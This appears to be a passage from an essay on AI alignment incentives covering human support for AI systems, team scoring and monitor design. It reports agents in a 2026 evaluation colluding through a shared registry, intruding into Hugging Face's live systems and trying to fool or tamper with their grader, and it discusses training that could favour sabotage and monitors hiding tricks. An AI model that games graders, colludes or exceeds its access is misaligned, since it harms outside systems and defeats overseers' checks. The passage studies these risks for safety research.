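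If failures occur in 2% of generations and helping takes 10% of a system's resources, the helpful share is 20% when targeting is perfect and systems do not repair themselves. The share falls to 8% when targeting is 90% accurate, and to zero when accuracy is below about 86%. Even with perfect targeting, the share falls to zero once systems can restore themselves a fifth as well as people can restore them. Rewards in normal times are much more effective. With 90% accuracy, a reward worth 12.5% of a system's normal output makes full alignment the best strategy.

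The necessary human support may not last. AI systems can invest in restoring themselves, and as their number grows, limited human help can become too little for each. Checking which systems deserve support also takes effort, and people who don't check may still share the benefits. If they benefit as much as those who check, selection in the model eliminates the people who check.

Lo and Zhao treat accuracy as a fixed number in this part of the model, although AI systems could lower it by learning to look helpful. In their analysis of human control, strong penalties combined with imperfect evaluation can favour apparent compliance or evasion. The model therefore supports targeted rewards only as far as people can keep judging the systems accurately.

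### Gaming and scoring in teams of agents

Scoring agents separately doesn't keep them from working together to game the score. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation from the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents worked on cybersecurity tasks in separate environments. The agents found a software registry that they could all reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of their activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grader. Some agents refused or held back, and some helped others with no benefit to themselves.

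Each agent was judged on its own task, so a shared score can't explain the cooperation. The incident shows that a trick can spread among agents while they work, without any selection among them, if they can communicate. It doesn't show how the agents acquired these habits.

Most tumours die with their host. Similarly, if one copy of a model develops a bad habit during a task and developers then discard everything it wrote, the habit disappears. But the facial cancer of Tasmanian devils survives by spreading to new hosts through bites, and a model's bad habit can survive by spreading through shared memory. Redwood Research expects this risk to grow, because an ambitious goal might have to arise in only one copy before it spread to others.

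Teams might also be less safe than single agents even if no agent games its score. If every agent expects another to check the work, none of them might do it. Putting one agent in charge of safety might help, and it wouldn't require changing how the agents are scored.

Muir's results with hens suggest changing the score, and some common training methods resemble selecting the best hen in each cage. In one method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces each attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. If four attempts each earn 0.5, none has an advantage. If one attempt could reduce the other three rewards to zero while keeping its own, the average would fall to 0.125 and that attempt would have an advantage of 0.375. Redwood Research mentions this as a way training might favour sabotage. Running the attempts in separate environments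 should prevent it, but agents that work in a shared environment could have the opportunity to sabotage each other.

A shared team score would remove the reward for such sabotage, but it would also slow learning. If ten agents contribute equally and independently to a score, nine-tenths of the variation each agent sees comes from the other nine. Each would need about ten times as many attempts to learn as well from the team's score as from its own.

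The greater problem is that a shared score also rewards the team for hiding a successful trick. A monitor that shares the team's reward would lose some of it by reporting the trick. If the monitor instead earns its own reward for accurate reports, even a reward-seeker has a reason to expose another copy of itself, as long as it expects the developers to recognise the trick. This suggests giving the agents who do the work a shared score and the monitor a separate one. Nobody seems to have tested whether training agents this way reduces gaming.
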